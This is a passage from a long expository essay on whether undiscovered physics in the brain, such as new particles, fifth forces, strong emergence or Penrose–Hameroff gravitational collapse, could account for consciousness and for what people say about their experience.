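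Synapses add more noise. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, transmitter release depends on so few molecules that their random behaviour does not average out.

Supporters of quantum theories often reply that brains can amplify tiny events. Jedlicka (2017), in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, argues that feedback in a nonlinear system such as the brain could magnify quantum events until they affect the system's behaviour, although he says direct experimental evidence is still missing.

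But amplification magnifies thermal noise as well. If X shifts a neuron's voltage by a fiftieth as much as thermal noise does, it determines whether the neuron fires only on the rare occasions when everything else leaves the neuron almost exactly at the threshold for firing. X would influence some firings, but the brain could not use it to convey that the coffee is bitter unless something first separated the signal from the noise.

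The estimate assumes a sensor in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, but some chemical reactions are not in equilibrium. Many biologists think that migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through such a reaction, although the field shifts the energy of an electron's spin by only a few billionths of an electronvolt. A very weak influence can therefore sometimes be useful, but using one seems to require specialised molecules, which supporters of X would need to identify in neurons.

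### Strong, weak or absent

X's effect on neurons can be strong, weak or absent, and each option causes trouble.

If the process has a strong effect on neurons, physiologists should already have measured it. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the shape, threshold and spread of the spike in a squid's nerve fibre using only sodium and potassium currents. They also predicted that charges moving inside the membrane would produce tiny currents, which other researchers recorded about twenty years later. If the process shifted an ion channel's energy by as much as a one-millivolt change in membrane voltage does, it would change the voltage at which the channel opens.

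A supporter could answer that much of this evidence comes from squid nerves and from frog eggs made to produce the channels, whereas X acts only in conscious brains. That is possible, but the supporter then has to explain what in a conscious brain switches X on. An undiscovered force would also have to be consistent with laboratory limits on new forces. Electromagnetic field theories avoid this problem because researchers have already measured ephaptic coupling.

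If the effect is weak, the brain needs some way to collect it from a great many channels or to detect it with special molecules. A weak effect also makes it harder to explain how selection could have favoured sensitivity to X. A mutation that made one kind of channel slightly more sensitive to X would probably not change an animal's behaviour, so selection would not favour it. Selection also doesn't always improve a sensor when a signal is available. In Duran-Urriago and Marzen's model, potassium channels came to carry less information about the potassium around them as they evolved. Duran-Urriago and Marzen suggest that the channels may not need to sense their surroundings, or that their other functions may interfere with sensing.

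If X has no effect, it avoids both problems, but people would say exactly the same things about their experience whether or not X occurred.

There is some room between strong and weak, so this trilemma is not a proof. Suppose X shifts a channel's energy by 0.0005 electronvolts, the equivalent of 0.04 millivolts. By the same formula, about 11,000 readings would raise the signal one standard deviation above chance, and the shift would be ten times the thermal voltage noise. An experimenter who measured channels one cell at a time could easily miss it. So the ion channel example rules out very faint new influences on neurons, unless the brain has a special way to detect them, but it doesn't rule out all new influences. It also gives supporters an effect size to aim for.

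### Why do people say they are conscious?

The oldest and sharpest form of the report question is a problem for people who think experience has no effects. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), calls it the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He distinguishes judgments about the world ("That's red") from judgments about one's own experience ("I'm having a red sensation now") and about experience in general ("Sensations are mysterious"). He uses "judgment" to mean only the state that inclines a person to say such things and to act accordingly, so a zombie can have judgments too.

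It is not very strange if neurons alone explain why someone says that a book is red. It is much stranger if neurons alone explain why someone says that they have a sensation of red. The paradox comes from four claims, each of which Chalmers thinks is probably true:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not, by themselves, settle whether anyone is conscious.
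4. People know that they are conscious.

The first two claims imply that a physical explanation of what people say about consciousness is possible. Given the third, that explanation need not mention consciousness, which makes it hard to see how people know that they are conscious. Usually, when someone knows a fact, the fact helps to explain their belief. People believe in stars, for example, partly because there are stars. If the supposed fact doesn't help to explain the belief, as perhaps with UFOs, that is normally a reason to doubt the belief.

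Like the zombie Carroll, Chalmers's zombie twin writes everything Chalmers writes, including chapters on the mysteries of consciousness. Whatever happens in the twin's brain to produce those chapters also happens in Chalmers's brain.

Physicalists can reject the third claim. Someone could explain a thermometer's reading entirely in terms of molecules, but temperature would still be part of the explanation, because the facts about molecules include the facts about temperature. If experience is related to the brain in the same way, it helps to cause what people say about it. Chalmers agrees that this would solve the problem, but he thinks the zombie argument shows that experience is not like temperature.

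Carroll uses the paradox to argue for physicalism. He says that under passive mentalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, a person is like a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff". The person can never look inside, because what they learned would change their behaviour.

In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll treats saying "I have conscious experience" as a behaviour. If a purely physical world and a world fundamentally made of mind obey the same equations, the same movements of particles cause a person to say the sentence in both. Saying it is therefore no evidence about which world the speaker is in.

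The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff replied that consciousness could still play a role in a world made of it. Carroll answered with two identical tables, one of wood and one of iron, each holding up a coffee cup. The iron table holds up its cup, but being made of iron does not explain why the cup stays up, since the wooden table works equally well. The comparison is fair if the question is why people talk as they do. Goff could say that he is asking what the table is made of, but then he needs a reason to prefer iron that does not come from anything the cup does.

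Probability theory makes the difficulty more exact. After hearing someone say that they have feelings, the odds that they really do are

new odds = old odds × P(says so | has feelings) / P(says so | has no feelings)

If a being without feelings would say the same thing as a person with them, the statement is equally probable either way and does not change the odds that the speaker has feelings. The same calculation applies to any brain state, including those behind a person's confidence that they have feelings. Some people conclude that nobody has ever had evidence, in the usual statistical sense, that they feel anything, and that people can only start by assuming they do.

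### Knowing experience directly

Chalmers replies that people with toothache are justified in believing they are in pain because they have the pain, which is itself the evidence. They do not infer the belief from their words or the state of their brain. He calls this relation to the pain "acquaintance". The zombie twin has the same brain states but no pain, so it lacks the evidence. When critics object that the twin would say the same thing, Chalmers answers "So what?" The person in pain can rule out being the twin, even though an outsider cannot tell the two apart.

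Chalmers rejects a weaker reply, that beliefs about experience count as knowledge because they reliably go with experience in the actual world, even though experience does not cause them. He objects that nobody could be certain this connection holds, whereas people are certain that they are conscious. A person can imagine being a brain in a vat, with everything seeming the same but no outside world. In his view, nobody can imagine everything seeming the same without experience, because experience is part of how things seem. He still allows that people make mistakes about their experiences, for example when they are distracted.

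Acquaintance may explain how a person can be justified in believing they are in pain, but not why their mouth produces the right words. If experience has no effects, the match between the words and the pain is another case of psychophysical harmony. Chalmers accepts that this is odd but thinks the alternatives are worse.

The reply also creates a problem for believers in new physics. Acquaintance does not require experience to affect neurons, so someone who thinks known physics governs the whole brain can appeal to it just as well. Anyone who relies on acquaintance can no longer use people's reports as a reason to believe in X.

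### Does new physics answer the report question?

The physicist Avshalom Elitzur took the opposite approach in 1989. Like Brownstein later, he concluded from what people say about consciousness that it affects matter. In terms of the paradox, he rejected causal closure.

Chalmers doubts that a new force or field would help explain consciousness, because one can still imagine a zombie with it in its brain. The force or field would make the zombie talk about consciousness too.

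This objection is right about explanation, but a process that affects speech still differs from one that does not. If X helps to produce the words "that's bitter", and X is the physical basis of the bitter taste, then the report depends on that basis. A believer in new physics who thinks X and the taste are the same thing can say that the taste caused the report. Physicalists who identify the taste with ordinary brain activity say the same.

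For this to work, X has to carry information, not just nudge neurons. Suppose X pushes channels one way when coffee tastes bitter and the other way when it tastes sweet, by a millionth of an electronvolt each time. Even under ideal conditions, the brain would need about four billion independent readings to get one bit of information, enough for a single yes-or-no answer. People can describe a taste in far more detail than that within a second or two.

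Ordinary neurons may also explain the reports without X. Chalmers imagines a machine that can use what its sensors detect but has no access to how they work. If asked how it knows that a tricycle is red, it would probably answer that the tricycle just looks red. If it could reflect on its own states, it might wonder why red looks the way it does. Chalmers (2018) calls the task of explaining why people say such things the "meta-problem" of consciousness.

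Some philosophers think that solving the meta-problem would remove any reason to believe in experience as something further, just as explaining why people report UFOs removes a reason to believe in UFOs. Chalmers considers this the most powerful argument against his view. He rejects it because experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, not something people came to believe in to explain what people say.

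X has no such protection, because it is a hypothesis. People may be directly acquainted with the bitterness of coffee, but nobody is directly acquainted with a collapsing quantum state or an unknown force. If ordinary neurons fully explain why people say that coffee tastes bitter, supporters of X need other evidence that it is involved. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which changing only X in the brain changed what people said they felt.

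## Could there be an undiscovered particle or force in the brain?

On the most literal reading of "new physics", X is a particle or force that nobody has found. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that no such thing could make a difference to a brain. Most of his evidence comes from particle colliders, and much of the argument is about why results from colliders should apply to brains at all. It has six steps:

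1. At everyday energies, the laws of physics take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment at those energies.
3. Within this framework, it could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields could behave differently, or there could be extra fields.
4. If the known fields behaved differently enough to matter, this would go against both experiment and the way such theories normally work.
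5. Experiments show that any extra fields are too heavy, too weak or too rare to matter.
6. So we have good reason to think that physicists know all the laws underlying everyday life.

Carroll claims only that whatever physicists have yet to discover does not affect how the atoms in a person move. He expects physicists to discover more particles, and he doesn't claim that knowing the laws of particles helps anyone understand psychology. His argument also doesn't rule out the view he calls passive mentalism, on which experience has no effect on atoms.

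### Where the Core Theory applies

A field is a quantity with a value at every point in space. In a quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields, with electrons in one field and photons in another. An effective field theory has an upper energy limit, called the cutoff, and physicists use the theory only below it.

Physicists know in advance that whether an effective field theory holds depends on how much energy particles exchange when they interact. Newton's law of gravity has no built-in limit like this. Astronomers had to discover by observation that it fails when gravity is strong, and nothing in the law ruled out its failing when gravity is very weak instead, or for antimatter.

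This works because heavy particles and very short-distance processes have little effect at low energies. They change the values of constants such as masses and charges, which physicists measure anyway, and they add correction terms that shrink as the energy falls. For a simple field φ, the potential energy looks like this:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the particle's mass, Λ is the cutoff, and the c's are plain numbers. At energy E, each term after φ⁴ is smaller than the one before it by a factor of roughly E/Λ.

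Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider and elsewhere have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per interaction. Chemistry involves a few electronvolts. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6, and pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6. At 10 electronvolts, the φ⁵ term is about ten billion times weaker than the φ⁴ term, and the φ⁶ term is ten billion times weaker again. The energy per interaction matters here, not the total energy of an object. A speeding bullet carries a lot of energy, but each proton in it has only about 0.01 electronvolts.

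Carroll assumes that the c's are neither enormous nor tiny, which physicists call "naturalness", but his argument about the brain depends little on this assumption. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam, 2024) discusses two apparent exceptions, the mass of the Higgs boson and the cosmological constant, both much smaller than physicists would expect. An effect on the brain would instead need a c that is far too large, around ten billion for the φ⁵ term. These terms also grow with energy, so one just big enough to matter in chemistry would have been impossible to miss in a collider.

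The argument depends more on its first step, that the laws take this form. Here Carroll relies on the physicist Steven Weinberg, who argued that a theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, makes widely separated experiments independent of one another, and produces particles at low energies. This would be true even if the deepest level of reality consists of strings or something stranger. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

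### Why colliders would have found the particle

Now suppose that X is a new particle that drifts through the brain and interacts with electrons. Carroll's reference for this idea is a novel, Philip Pullman's *The Amber Spyglass*. For X to push an electron, the two must exchange something, which Carroll calls Y:

electron + X → (exchange of Y) → electron + X

In quantum field theory, the formula for this process also describes another one:

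electron + positron → Y → X + anti-X

Anything that can push an electron can also come out of a collision between an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, provided the collision has enough energy. This follows from a relation called crossing symmetry. A diagram of the push becomes a diagram of the collision if you turn the page by ninety degrees and treat any particle that now travels backwards in time as an antiparticle.

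Physicists ran such collisions at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), where they produced large numbers of Z bosons. The Z is a heavy, short-lived particle that often decays into neutrinos, which escape without leaving a trace. An unknown X would escape too, but it would give the Z one more way to decay and so shorten its life. A shorter life means a wider spread in the Z's measured energy. From measurements of this kind, physicists worked out how many types of light neutrino the Z decays into:

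2.9840 ± 0.0082

The Core Theory has three kinds of neutrino. A fourth light particle that interacted as strongly as a neutrino would have brought the count close to four, more than 120 margins of error from the measured value. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts, half the mass of the Z, interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

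The count covers only particles that a Z boson can decay into. Carroll argues that even a particle that interacted only with quarks, not electrons, would be detected indirectly, and he cites other searches that cover some of the particles the count misses.

An interaction as weak as a neutrino's would be useless to a neuron. About ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, and almost none of them disturb an atom in anyone's body.

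A heavier X could interact more strongly and still have gone undetected in colliders, but it would have to be rare. If such particles filled space, their total mass could not exceed that of dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity. For particles of 10¹¹ electronvolts, that limit allows about three per litre. A human brain, with its 10¹¹ neurons, would therefore contain at most about four at any moment. The brain could not make more, because creating one would take billions of times the energy of a chemical reaction.

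### Limits on a fifth force

X could instead be a force like gravity, whose individual particles are undetectable. Nobody has detected a graviton, the particle thought to carry gravity, but the combined pull of all the matter in the Earth keeps people on the ground. Perhaps a fifth force, in addition to gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, acts between neurons.

The heavier the particle that carries a force, the shorter the force's range:

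range in centimetres ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ / (mass in electronvolts)

A force that reached across a cell, say 20 micrometres, would need a carrier particle with a mass of about a hundredth of an electronvolt. Physicists look for such forces by measuring the pull between objects made of different materials. Carroll's limits come from a 2009 review of these experiments.

The limits can be turned into an effect on an ion channel. Suppose the force acts on mass, as gravity does, and that a channel protein weighs 5 × 10⁻²² kilograms. The energy it gains from all the tissue within range is about

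E = 4π · α · G · ρ · m · λ²

where α is the strength of the force relative to gravity, G is Newton's gravitational constant, ρ is the density of the tissue, m is the mass of the channel and λ is the range.

| Range | Strongest force the experiments allow | Greatest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | a thousandth of gravity | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ eV per channel |
| 1 micrometre | a billion times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | 3 × 10⁻¹² eV per channel |
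| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom's width) | a millionth of electromagnetism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ eV per pair of atoms |

The limits are looser at short range because the test objects must be small and stray electric forces between them are hard to eliminate.

A force a billion times as strong as gravity would produce a signal of only three trillionths of an electronvolt, a thousandth of what migrating birds are thought to detect in the Earth's magnetic field. An ion channel would need (2kT/E)² independent readings, or about 4 × 10²⁰, to raise this signal to one standard deviation above chance. If each of the brain's neurons had a million channels, and every channel gave a reading every millisecond, the whole brain would take about four seconds to collect them. This estimate is too generous, because only the part of the force that changed with brain activity could carry information, and most of the tissue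 around a channel stays in place whether or not the neurons are firing.

Over distances the width of an atom, the limit on a new force is looser, and the effects of many atoms could add up. But a force with that range could not reach from one neuron to the next. It would also act between atoms in a test tube just as it would in a brain, so its effects would already be included in the chemistry that biologists measure. It might be new physics, but it would have no special connection with consciousness.

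These experiments assume that the strength of the force depends on how many electrons, protons and neutrons an object contains. They would miss a force that depended on how those particles were arranged.

### Happy and sad electrons

Perhaps the new ingredient is an extra property of known particles. Panpsychists sometimes compare consciousness to electric charge, as a property of fundamental particles. Carroll asks what would happen if an electron could be in a "happy" or "sad" state without any change in its position or spin.

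Physicists would have noticed. When they calculate how often a process occurs, they add up the contributions from every state the particles could be in. Electrons and positrons each have two spin states, and the calculations match experiment only if they have no other states. If electrons could also be happy or sad, for example, a collision that can create an electron and a positron would have twice as many ways to do so, and would produce them about twice as often.

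Chemistry would change as well. No two electrons can be in exactly the same state, so the innermost shell of an atom holds just two, one for each spin. If electrons also came in happy and sad versions, it would hold four. Lithium's three electrons would all fit inside it, and lithium would no longer be the metal used in batteries.

If every electron is happy, there is no conflict with experiment, but then happiness cannot affect what electrons do. A panpsychist could also say that mental states are not states in the physicist's sense. Carroll objects that this avoids the conflict by making the proposal vaguer.

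### Laws that apply only in brains

A brain is much more complicated than anything physicists collide. Could electrons follow the Core Theory in a collider but different laws in a brain?

People who think the brain could contain an undiscovered particle or force often appeal to strong emergence, in which a whole has properties that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts and their laws. Ordinary, or weak, emergence is uncontroversial. For example, a single water molecule is not wet, but the wetness of water follows from what its molecules do.

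"Strong emergence" is used in two senses. Kent calls consciousness strongly emergent because the known laws of physics do not explain it. That alone would not change how any particle moves. The stronger sense adds that the whole acts on its parts, making them behave in ways their own laws would not predict. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) attributes to Chalmers the view that consciousness will turn out to be the only case of this in nature, and that it would require new physics.

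In the more ambitious version, electrons behave differently whenever the surrounding matter is complex enough. This conflicts with locality, the principle that a field is directly affected only by the fields at the same point. An electron in a neuron responds to the electric field where it is, and distant parts of the brain can influence it only by changing that field. An electron in a rock obeys the same equation. For complexity to change an electron's behaviour, the electron would have to respond to an arrangement of atoms spread over several centimetres, with nothing to carry the information to it.

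Carroll adds that complexity matters little at the scale of particles. He divides the brain's volume into cubes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres wide, the length below which an electron no longer behaves like a simple particle. A brain fills about 10³² of these cubes but contains roughly 10²⁷ particles, fewer than one for every 100,000 cubes. At an electron's scale, a brain is nearly empty space, and particle physics gives no reason to expect the laws to change there.

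### What the argument takes for granted

Carroll says that his argument is not a proof, and he lists three ways it could fail. First, locality could be false, so that a collection of electrons, protons and neutrons might produce a new force when it forms a human brain but not when it forms a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully. Second, quantum outcomes might be less random than the standard rule implies, as in some theories of consciousness. Third, the world might not be entirely physical.

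Collider data rule out new particles and forces that behave like the ones we know, but they don't by themselves rule out other new influences in the brain. Ruling those out requires assuming that no other kinds exist, and the evidence for that assumption comes from experiments on things much simpler than brains.

### Has anyone tested physics in a conscious brain?

In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, Page points out that physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside living people. Kent similarly says the idea that quantum theory captures everything about brains "has certainly not been well tested".

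Page describes one effect that such experiments might have missed. Suppose a brain's quantum state determines, by some rule, which experiences occur. A person's experience seems to contain many bits of information, but only about six kinds of field are noticeably active in a human body. A simple rule that used the fields at one point at a time could not distinguish enough experiences, so the rule probably has to depend on many points at once. If the rule also affects how the brain changes over time, a signal might cross the region containing those points faster than light.

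Page estimates that the time saved would be 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) if the region is 3 nanometres across, and about 300 picoseconds if it is the size of a large part of the cortex. The energy involved could be anything from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000 electronvolts. Energies at the top of that range would tear molecules apart, which biochemists would have noticed, and those at the bottom are hopelessly small. One test would be to aim X-rays at one side of the region and see whether any came out of the other side too early. Page thinks the most likely result is no effect.

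Carroll replies that physicists don't need to test every object separately, because the domain of an effective field theory depends on energy, and the energies in a brain are well within that domain. This is a good answer if locality holds, but if the worry is that locality itself fails in brains, he assumes what Page and Kent are asking physicists to check.

We also have more direct evidence than Page allows. Doctors can use magnetic resonance to identify molecules in a conscious person's brain by the frequencies at which the molecules' hydrogen nuclei respond to a magnetic field. These frequencies also depend on the electrons around each nucleus, and they match those of the same molecules in a test tube to well within one part per million. So most electrons and protons in a conscious brain seem to behave much as they do elsewhere. But each measurement averages over about a cubic centimetre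 of tissue, so it would miss a change that affected only a few molecules or lasted only a moment.

Kent wants physicists to "stress-test" quantum theory much more widely, including in experiments on living organisms. That seems reasonable even to someone who expects Carroll to be right, because the experiments would replace an inference with a measurement. But the lack of such tests isn't evidence that brains are special, since nobody has done precise particle physics inside other ordinary things, such as fruit, either.

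### Goff's reply and the filter function

In a discussion with Carroll, Goff suggested that strong emergence could create new kinds of behaviour without really violating the Core Theory. Carroll replied that it couldn't, because the Core Theory predicts what all the particles in a brain will do next, given their current state. If they do anything else, the theory is wrong about brains.

Three years later, Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, worked out what a consistent version of strong emergence would look like. In their scheme, the next state of an electron is the sum of three parts:

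next state = (what it does alone) + (effect of its neighbours) + σ × (new effect)

The first two parts are ordinary physics. The "filter function" σ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when only a few particles are involved, as in a collider, but might be nonzero when atoms are arranged as they are in a brain.

The new effect could take two forms. In the first, it would depend only on where the brain's particles are and what they are doing, including particles far from the ones it acts on. A complete description of the particles would still determine everything, but physicists who studied only small systems would have missed one of the laws. In the second, the effect would also depend on variables that have no counterpart in particle physics, such as the state of a mind. Carroll and Parola call this "augmented emergence", and it is close to what most people mean by strong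 emergence.

In augmented emergence, particle physics is accurate for small systems but doesn't apply to some large ones. That may be close to what Goff had in mind, in which case he and Carroll disagree less about what is possible than about what counts as violating the Core Theory. For Carroll, the theory covers every low-energy process, so a new effect in the brain would violate it. Someone who thinks experiments support the theory only for the kinds of system physicists have tested could say the same effect falls outside it.

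Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to believe in such a filter, and many reasons to doubt it. A serious theory would have to give well-defined equations, avoid runaway instabilities, and respect conservation laws or break them by less than experiments can detect. They think this kind of emergence is more plausible when the parts are themselves complex, like cells or people, because such parts, unlike electrons, can measure and remember what is around them.

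The filter function explains how a new law could have escaped detection, but not how neurons could use the law. Its supporters would still have to say which arrangements of atoms turn σ on, and why the new effect then opens the right ion channels at the right time. Physiologists could then test the theory, for instance by checking whether channels open at a slightly different voltage in a conscious brain than in a dish.

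### Does the small always determine the large?

Carroll also assumes that if physicists know what every particle does, they know in principle what the whole brain does. The physicist George Ellis disputes this in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), a reply to Luu and Meißner and to Sabine Hossenfelder. They had argued that effective field theories rule out strong emergence because these theories let physicists derive large-scale behaviour from small-scale laws. According to Ellis, Hossenfelder thinks that even election results could in principle be deduced this way.

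Ellis answers that the derivations are often not strict. Even when physicists know the underlying theory, they may have to model the large-scale behaviour separately, as if they didn't know it. The resulting model only resembles what follows from the underlying theory, and Ellis counts that as strong emergence. *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020), a response to Ellis, continues to defend weak emergence, the view that all the properties of a whole can in principle be deduced from its parts.

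Ellis may well be right that physicists cannot derive much of what they know about solids or cells. But X can affect behaviour only if some electron or ion moves differently from how the Core Theory predicts, and a gap in a derivation does not cause such a deviation.

Adlam's doubts are based on quantum field theory, which includes equations for how quantities such as the strength of a force change with the scale at which they are measured. Most physicists treat the smallest scale as basic and larger scales as consequences of it. Adlam points out that physicists can usually use the equations in the other direction, to calculate small-scale values from large-scale ones. Taking the larger scales as basic might also make some long-standing problems easier, such as the infinite quantities that appear in some theories at the smallest distances.

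If she is right, the usual picture of physics is partly wrong about which scale is basic. But her argument is about distances far smaller than an atom, and she says explicitly that it would not show that mental events are irreducible to physical ones. Whichever scale is basic, the equations for electrons in a neuron stay the same, so her proposal gives X no new way to affect them.

### Energy conservation

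An older objection is that anything outside known physics that moved matter in the brain would have to create energy. This objection is weak against a new physical force because, as Papineau pointed out, such a force could store energy and return it.

The energy problem is more serious for proposals in which consciousness changes the properties of particles. Carroll considers laws under which an electron's mass or charge depends on its situation, including the state of someone's mind. An electron's mass is equivalent to 511,000 electronvolts of energy. If thinking raised that mass by one part in a million, each electron would need about half an electronvolt more, roughly nineteen times the typical thermal energy. For all the electrons in a brain, the total would be roughly 35 million joules, about as much as burning a litre of petrol releases. A theory could avoid this by changing fewer electrons,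 changing them less, or drawing the energy from some mental reserve, but Carroll's point is that its supporters have to specify which.

Eccles thought he could avoid the problem. He held that the mind adds no energy and only selects among outcomes that quantum physics already allows (*From Maps to Metabolism*, 2026). This proposal remains highly contested, and it requires the probabilities of those outcomes to change.

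The philosophers Alin Cucu and J. Brian Pitts think that dualists need not hold that energy is conserved in the brain. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that a system conserves energy if the laws governing it stay the same over time. If a non-physical mind acted on a brain, this condition would fail there, and we should expect the brain's energy to change. Energy conservation would still hold elsewhere. Anyone who insists that it must hold in the brain is therefore assuming that no such mind acts there, which is the point in dispute. Cucu and Pitts think a good objection would have to come from studying brains.

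Measuring the brain's energy use would probably not settle the question, though. Suppose X gave each ion channel 0.0005 electronvolts, which is enough to matter if a neuron combines many readings. If it did this a thousand times a second to a million channels in every neuron, it would supply about 8 milliwatts. That is 0.04% of the roughly 20 watts the brain uses, and it would be very hard to detect among the normal fluctuations in a living brain. It would be better to look at the channels themselves.

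## Penrose and Hameroff's proposal that collapse produces consciousness

The Core Theory gives the probability of each outcome of a quantum event, but it doesn't explain how one outcome becomes real and the others disappear. Penrose thinks that gravity causes this collapse and that brains evolved to exploit it. He and Hameroff developed the idea in the 1990s and named it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It doesn't require an undiscovered particle, so the collider results don't count against it, but it does require quantum outcomes to be less random than the standard rule implies. Carroll said this was one of the three ways his own argument could fail.

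Chalmers and Kent start from experience. Penrose started from mathematics.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical understanding

A process is computable if a computer program could reproduce it, given unlimited time and memory. Penrose argues that mathematical understanding is not computable, and his argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G(F), F would contradict itself. So F cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

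Penrose's argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that everything mathematicians can establish about whole numbers comes from an algorithm, equivalent to some formal system F.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. So they can see that G(F) is true.
4. But F cannot prove G(F).
5. So mathematicians can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

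Most critics reject the second step. Nobody has written down the F that supposedly describes human mathematicians, and if somebody did, it might be too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was sound. Mathematicians have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his logic were secure until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 debate with Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he is very confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The usual axioms of set theory also seem consistent to him, but he has no idea whether they remain so when someone adds an axiom about an extremely large kind of infinity. He guesses by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from guessing in the same way. Alan Turing gave essentially this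 answer earlier in his paper on machine intelligence, where he saw no reason to require machines to be infallible when people aren't.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. He also offered a second version of the argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician who trusts her own methods can reason, "If I am F, then F is sound", and then derive a Gödel sentence that she shouldn't be able to reach if she were F. Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound. A computer program with the same certainty about itself would fall into the same contradiction. If so, no consistent reasoner can be certain of its own soundness in this way, and a person could still be a program.

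By late 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page paper that the AI company Anthropic posted in December, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces with a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of it.

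These results don't refute the Gödel argument. A proof that a checker accepts is a derivation within a fixed formal system, and a program that listed every possible derivation would eventually reach it. Penrose never denied this. He claims that no single sound system captures everything people could come to know, and a proof inside one system has no bearing on that. We also can't tell from these results whether the AI systems have experiences.

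AI systems running on ordinary computer chips have now found proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians for decades. This weakens an intuitive reason for finding Penrose's conclusion plausible, that discovering a deep proof seems to take an insight no machine could have. Penrose could say that the systems learned from human writing and understand nothing. But if a system can settle such problems without understanding, then mathematicians' success in proving theorems is no longer evidence of a non-computable process in their brains. He would need to point to something that people can reliably establish and computers can't, and nobody has found an example.

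Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Aaronson also objects that even if the brain contained a device that could do this, the device would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer, so he doesn't see how it would make consciousness less mysterious. At the same debate, Penrose suggested replacing the Gödel argument with one about natural selection.

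### From mathematics to gravity

If understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable too. The Schrödinger equation can't describe such a process, because a computer can simulate it to any desired accuracy, though perhaps very slowly. Penrose concluded that the only serious candidate was collapse, where he thinks quantum theory is incomplete. According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees with supporters of many worlds about what the current theory implies, but considers this a reason to change it.

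Penrose needs a law that selects outcomes in a way that is neither random nor computable. Randomness alone would not help him. A computer connected to a Geiger counter could produce a sequence of digits that no program would reproduce, but it wouldn't understand more mathematics as a result.

His reason for bringing in gravity is independent of the Gödel argument. In general relativity, a mass curves the space and time around it. If a lump of matter is in a superposition of two places, there should also be a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. But the Schrödinger equation describes how a state changes over time, and there is no exact way to match the moments of one spacetime with those of the other. Penrose infers that the energy of the superposition is slightly uncertain and that, like an unstable particle, it lasts only for a limited time:

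τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here τ is the average lifetime of the superposition and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object superposed in two places, imagine two copies of it that attract each other only by gravity. E_G is the energy it would take to move one copy from the position of the other to its own. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already reached the same formula by another route. With his choice of numerical factor,

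E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and δρ is the difference in density between the two arrangements at each point.

The more mass a superposition displaces, the sooner it collapses. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) estimate in *Consciousness in the universe* that an isolated electron could stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more, but a ten-kilogram cat that was both alive and dead would become one or the other in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. These times are averages, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so a single collapse can come earlier or later.

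In the best-known version of the theory, a conscious moment happens every 25 milliseconds, to match a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. The formula then gives

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J

Hameroff and Penrose give 10⁻²⁹ joules, which doesn't follow from their formula. The typical thermal energy of a molecule in the brain is 0.027 electronvolts, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a trillion times the energy their formula does give.

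The physicist Jack Tuszynski and colleagues asked how an energy as small as E_G could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose replied that it doesn't have to, because E_G is an uncertainty in energy rather than a force. It determines how long the superposition lasts, much as the spread in a Z boson's energy is related to its short lifetime. The two alternatives have almost the same energy, so selecting one of them takes no force.

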